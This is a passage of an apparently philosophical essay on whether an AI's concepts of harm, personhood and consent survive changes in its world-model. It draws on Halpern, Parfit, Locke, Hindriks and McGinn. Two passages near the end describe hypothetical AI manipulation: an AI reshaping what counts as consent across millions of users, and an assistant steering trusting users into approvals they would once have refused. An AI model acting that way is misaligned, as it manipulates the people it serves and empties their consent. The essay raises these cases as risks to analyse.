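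Bob thinks the model also leaves out an action. He says he would have swerved around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If he is right and we add alerting him as a third action, that alternative is worth 1 with nothing held fixed, and the harm is strict.

| Model | Best alternative for Bob | Harm? | Strict harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One outcome variable, two actions | 0 | No | No |
| Separate variables for the two collisions, two actions | 1, if we hold fixed that the cars didn't collide | Yes | No |
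| Separate variables for the two collisions, three actions | 1 | Yes | Yes |

The crash is the same in every row. An ontology shift can split or merge variables in this way, so an AI could change its judgment about whether it had harmed Bob without learning anything new about what happened to him.

Halpern, in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014), shows that as we add variables to a model, the answer to "Did X cause Y?" can alternate between yes and no indefinitely, even if every relation among the old variables stays the same. The alternation stops if we consider only alternatives that are at least as normal as what happened. An added variable can then change a yes to a no, but later variables can't change it back. This helps an AI only if it shares our sense of what is normal. Halpern and Hitchcock, in *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011), suggest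 that new variables don't change the answer unless they add a new causal path, as splitting the collision did.

Merging variables can also make a model's predictions wrong. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives an example of a simplified model that fits everything we would observe but wrongly predicts what would happen if we intervened. An AI with such a model could forecast injuries well but be wrong about which of its actions would prevent them.

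### Who sets the baseline

Both definitions of harm need a baseline that the causal model doesn't supply. Beckers and colleagues compare a diner who doesn't tip in the United States with one who doesn't tip in Europe. The causal model and the waiter's preferences can be the same in both cases. But American waiters count on tips, so it is natural to treat receiving one as the default there, which means only the American waiter is harmed.

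Richens and colleagues give a more troubling pair of cases. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Alice shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death by Eve. The two cases have the same equations, in which Bob's best outcome is worth 2, the one Alice brings about is worth 1, and the one Eve would have brought about is worth 0. The harm is zero in both cases if we compare what Alice did with what would have happened otherwise, and 2 − 1 = 1 in both if we ignore her effect on Eve. Richens and colleagues think that the theft harmed Bob but that the shooting didn't, in the sense that matters morally, so they use a different measure for each. An AI that carried over only the structure of its old model, as de Blanc's procedure does, couldn't tell which measure to use.

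Each side offers a counterexample to the other's definition of harm. Richens and colleagues imagine an officer who doesn't try to save a drowning soldier. One sniper would have shot the soldier if the officer had attempted a rescue, and another shoots him because the officer doesn't. The soldier dies either way, yet on Beckers and colleagues' definition the officer harmed him, because we may hold fixed that the first sniper didn't fire. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who follows the guidelines and gives a drug that causes a rare, terrible reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, then on Richens and colleagues' definition we compare the doctor's action with itself and find no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that we can choose no treatment as the default instead.

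That reply seems right, but accepting it means giving up the belief that "Did that harm her?" has one answer. I think we can give up that belief and still be talking about harm, since people already accept that a treatment can be harmful compared with rest and beneficial compared with surgery.

Cohen's relational form of dispositionalism is the theory of color that best suits harm. Just as a surface can be one color for one viewer and another for the next, an event can be harmful relative to one baseline and harmless relative to another, and people's expectations often supply the baseline. The strongest objection is that people can expect terrible things. Suppose everyone in a household expects the master to beat the servants, and a servant's life is worth 1 without beatings and 0.6 with them. If custom sets the baseline at 0.6, the beatings don't leave any servant below it, so they harm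 nobody. We could set the baseline at what a servant deserves to expect, but then we are using a value judgment to define harm. A realist avoids the problem by saying that the beatings are bad because they hurt, whatever anyone expected.

Baselines are especially hard to choose when an AI changes people's opinions. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that if we compare readers with their earlier selves, we count every change as harm, even when a news service has only informed them. We could instead ask how their views would have shifted without the service, but "without the service" might mean with a rival service, a random selection of articles or no news at all.

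### What a person is made of

John Locke defined a person in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* as a thinking being that can consider itself as the same thinking thing at different times and places. On this account, a person goes wherever their consciousness goes. If a prince's consciousness, with all its memories, moved into a cobbler's body, the resulting person would be the prince and would be answerable for what the prince had done. Locke's definition doesn't mention what a person is made of, so a change in physics alone wouldn't threaten it.

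Many moral judgments depend on who is the same person as whom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) notes that we seem justified in holding people responsible only for what they themselves did, and in having special concern for our own futures. Many people also think it is fine for someone to accept a loss now for a greater gain later in their own life, but wrong to impose a loss on one person for another's gain.

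Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a person's survival consists in nothing more than physical and psychological facts, such as links of memory, intention and character. Two stages of a life are strongly connected if they share at least half as many direct links as people normally have from one day to the next. If a woman loses a tenth of her remaining links each year, she has 53 percent after six years and 48 percent after seven, so at 30 she is no longer strongly connected to herself at 23. But she is still strongly connected from each day to the next, and Parfit calls this overlapping chain continuity.

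Continuity can branch. If surgeons put each half of someone's brain into a different body, and both patients woke up with the original memories, both would be continuous with the original person. But they are two people, so they can't both be that person. Parfit concluded that identity is not what matters in survival, and that there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether some future person will be me. If he is right, a belief that seems central to the concept of a person is false, yet we can still talk about persons. We could hardly do so if we discovered that nothing ever thinks, remembers or plans.

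In *Human Concerns without Superlative Selves* (1997), Mark Johnston argued that our ordinary concern for persons never rested on a metaphysical picture, so it doesn't need one to survive. A mother who stops believing in souls has no reason to love her son less. Parfit had argued that if personal identity just consists in other facts, it can matter only if those other facts matter. Johnston objected that if everything consists in the movements of particles, the same reasoning would imply that nothing matters, because no particle's movement matters in itself. Parfit answered that his own argument applies only when two descriptions report the same fact in different words. He thought this was true of identity and continuity, but not of pain and the movements of particles.

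If Johnston is right, people can discover what persons are made of without having to derive their concern for persons again from the parts. This doesn't help an AI like the diamond maximizer, whose goal does depend on how it represents the world.

To identify persons, an AI has to track how earlier mental states lead to later ones. A system that manages a railway station by counting passengers per minute loses this information, because its records would be the same whether one man walked past ten times or ten men each walked past once.

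### The chimpanzee and the isotope

Even an AI that keeps all this information has to decide which creatures count as persons. Arbital's comparison between chimpanzees and carbon-14 shows how an engineering choice can determine the answer. Suppose an AI chooses a site for a noisy factory by minimizing the number of persons the factory disturbs. At the first site it would disturb 50 humans, and at the second it would disturb 30 humans and 40 chimpanzees. If the AI's definition of "person" requires recursive language, it counts 30 persons at the second site and chooses that one. If the definition requires only means-end reasoning and empathy, it counts 70 persons there and chooses the first. The AI's designers may have picked one of these definitions only because it made the model smaller.

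Data about human adults would rarely distinguish the two definitions, since nearly all adults meet both. Zoology wouldn't settle the choice between them either, because, according to Arbital, someone who asks whether a chimpanzee is truly a person usually wants to know how much we should care about chimpanzees. Our other convictions do narrow the choice, since hardly anyone would accept a definition that requires recursive language and therefore excludes human infants.

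If we wrongly exclude chimpanzees from the category of persons, they suffer for it, whereas carbon-14 can't be harmed when a diamond maximizer wrongly excludes it. So we have more reason to be cautious about persons than about carbon. Arbital suggests that it may help to move the clear cases to the new ontology first, and separately to find a way to identify the unclear cases and ask about them. An AI that did this could treat chimpanzees as persons until it had an answer.

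Realism suits the concept of a person best, at least in the clear cases. Locke's definition doesn't mention anyone's responses, and a castaway whom everyone has forgotten is still a person. The chimpanzee is the strongest objection, because we might know all the facts about it and still not have settled whether it is a person. A realist can say that personhood comes in degrees, like Parfit's connectedness, but the AI choosing the site would still need to know how much each degree counts. A projectivist can explain that we are expressing our concern when we draw the line between persons and non-persons. However, some minds with attitudes must exist before anybody can project personhood onto anything, and those minds already seem to be persons.

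### Consent has to happen

We believe that consent changes what others may do to us, that it must be free and informed, that we can usually withdraw it, and that it is something we actually give. Many people also think of it as a private act of will that our words merely report. That belief could be false, but even if neuroscientists found no such act in the brain, hospitals would still have to distinguish patients who had agreed to surgery from those who hadn't.

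The belief that consent must actually happen is much harder to give up. An AI might correctly predict which 980 of a clinic's 1,000 patients would agree to a blood test. If the clinic then drew their blood while they slept, without having asked, none of them would have consented. Consent therefore fits the response-dependence schema poorly, because the schema concerns how people would respond.

Hindriks (2006), in *Acceptance-dependence*, describes a type of concept that fits better. Shells are money on an island if and only if the islanders accept them as money. It isn't enough that they would accept them if someone suggested it. Sometimes a group leaves the decision to an authority. In a game where the score is whatever the referee calls, a bribed referee who calls a goal changes the score, even if she doesn't believe there was one. In other cases the group accepts a general rule, and the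 rule determines what counts:

*x* is F in context C if and only if group G in C accepts a rule according to which *x* is F

Hindriks's examples are money, goals and constitutional laws, but consent seems to work similarly. Holding out an arm counts as consent to a blood test if the people concerned accept a rule that makes it count. Consent therefore depends on two things that actually happen: these people accept the rule, and the patient holds out an arm.

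An AI that models only bodies and behavior could miss the rules that determine what counts as consent. At one clinic, holding out an arm is enough, while at another the patient has to sign a form. If a patient at each clinic holds out an arm and signs nothing, only the first has consented. Such an AI will be in the same internal state both times, so it can't distinguish consent from its absence, however precisely it tracks the patients' movements. A new law could also change whether holding out an arm counts as consent without changing anything in the room.

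An AI that modeled the whole society could learn rules from what happens when people break them, such as patients complaining and courts awarding damages. But a rule that nobody breaks leaves little trace in behavior. If both clinics always collect signatures, one because consent requires it and the other because its insurer wants the paperwork, their records may look the same, and an AI would probably have to read the rules or ask.

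Hindriks also notes that people can change what such a concept applies to by negotiating. If you persuade enough islanders to stop using shells as money, shells stop being money. An AI that talked to millions of people could change what counts as consent in the same way, without putting a drug in their water. For instance, it could get them used to the idea that anyone who keeps using a service has agreed to whatever the service does.

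The AI can also influence consent itself. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, imagines an assistant trained to get explicit approval before it does anything important. It becomes close to its users, because users who trust it are easier to help, and they begin to approve things they would once have refused. Spizzirri argues that the concept of consent has then split into explicit approval, which the assistant has, and unmanipulated autonomy, which may be missing. We already doubt consent given to a charming fraud, so the distinction may be less new than Spizzirri thinks. But an AI that learned "consent" only from records of people saying yes would have had no reason to make that distinction.

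To draw the distinction, the AI has to track how each approval came about, including its own part in it. Carroll and colleagues warn that an AI's ontology may not separate a person's preferences from their beliefs, or either from the AI itself. Such an AI could steer someone toward saying yes without any step in its planning that we would recognize as an attempt to change their mind. They also argue that people can't consent to influence they don't know about, but that someone who asks a recommender system to get them to learn more mathematics can consent to being influenced.

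Of the three theories of color, dispositionalism comes closest to fitting consent, if we replace the responses people would have with the rules they actually accept. The strongest objection to this view is that a whole community can be wrong about consent. Until 1991, English law treated a wife as having consented to sex with her husband by marrying him. Even if everyone in England had accepted that rule, many wives would not have consented. By contrast, Hindriks argues that a community can't be wrong about what its money is, as long as its members are right about one another's attitudes. A defender could say that accepted rules determine only which signs express consent, and that other facts determine whether the person giving the sign was free to refuse. This reply is plausible, but it means that an AI could know every rule a society accepts and still mistake submission for consent.

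### Shapes and colors among values

If each concept needs a different theory, one theory may not cover all values. McGinn suggests in *Primary and Secondary Values* that some values are like shapes and others are like colors. In McGinn's view, the badness of pain and the wrongness of breaking promises belong to the world, as an apple's roundness does. The value of chastity or monogamy is more like the apple's redness, because it depends on human attitudes that vary with time and place.

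McGinn considers the objection that values, unlike shapes, have no effects. One reply is that the comparison concerns independence from our minds, and something can be independent in this way without causing anything, as numbers perhaps are. Another is that we believe pain is bad because it is bad, which sounds like a causal claim. McGinn answers the objection that we can't perceive values by saying that anyone in pain immediately grasps that it is bad.

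It is hard to tell which values belong on which list. McGinn observes that we would be surprised to meet people who thought pain was a good thing, but not to meet people with different sexual customs. Surprise is weak evidence, though, because near-universal agreement may show only that humans are alike. We would also be surprised to meet people who loved the smell of rotting meat, and McGinn counts smell among the qualities that depend on us.

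Pain also differs from roundness because it requires a mind, whereas an apple would be round even if no minds existed. Pain may be bad whatever onlookers think of it. If so, an AI could ignore the onlookers, but it would still have to represent the one who suffers.

McGinn's distinction is more useful if we apply it within each concept. What counts as a promise depends on accepted practice, even if the wrongness of breaking one doesn't. Likewise, whether a patient consents with a nod or a signature depends on custom, but cutting open someone who has refused seems wrong regardless of custom. The pain of a beating is a harm in any country, but some harms depend on custom, such as not getting a tip where waiters expect one.

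An AI could therefore lose one of the three concepts without losing all of them, though losing the concept of a person would also mean losing consent, because the AI could no longer tell whose agreement it needed. It could still recognize some harm, since a dog with a broken leg is worse off whether or not it is a person. An AI that represented outcomes only as rates would lose harm, but it might still know who had signed which form. An AI that perfectly modeled bodies, minds and alternative outcomes, but not the rules people accept, would still recognize persons and most harms and would lose consent. It would treat a lifesaving operation as purely beneficial even if the patient had refused it.
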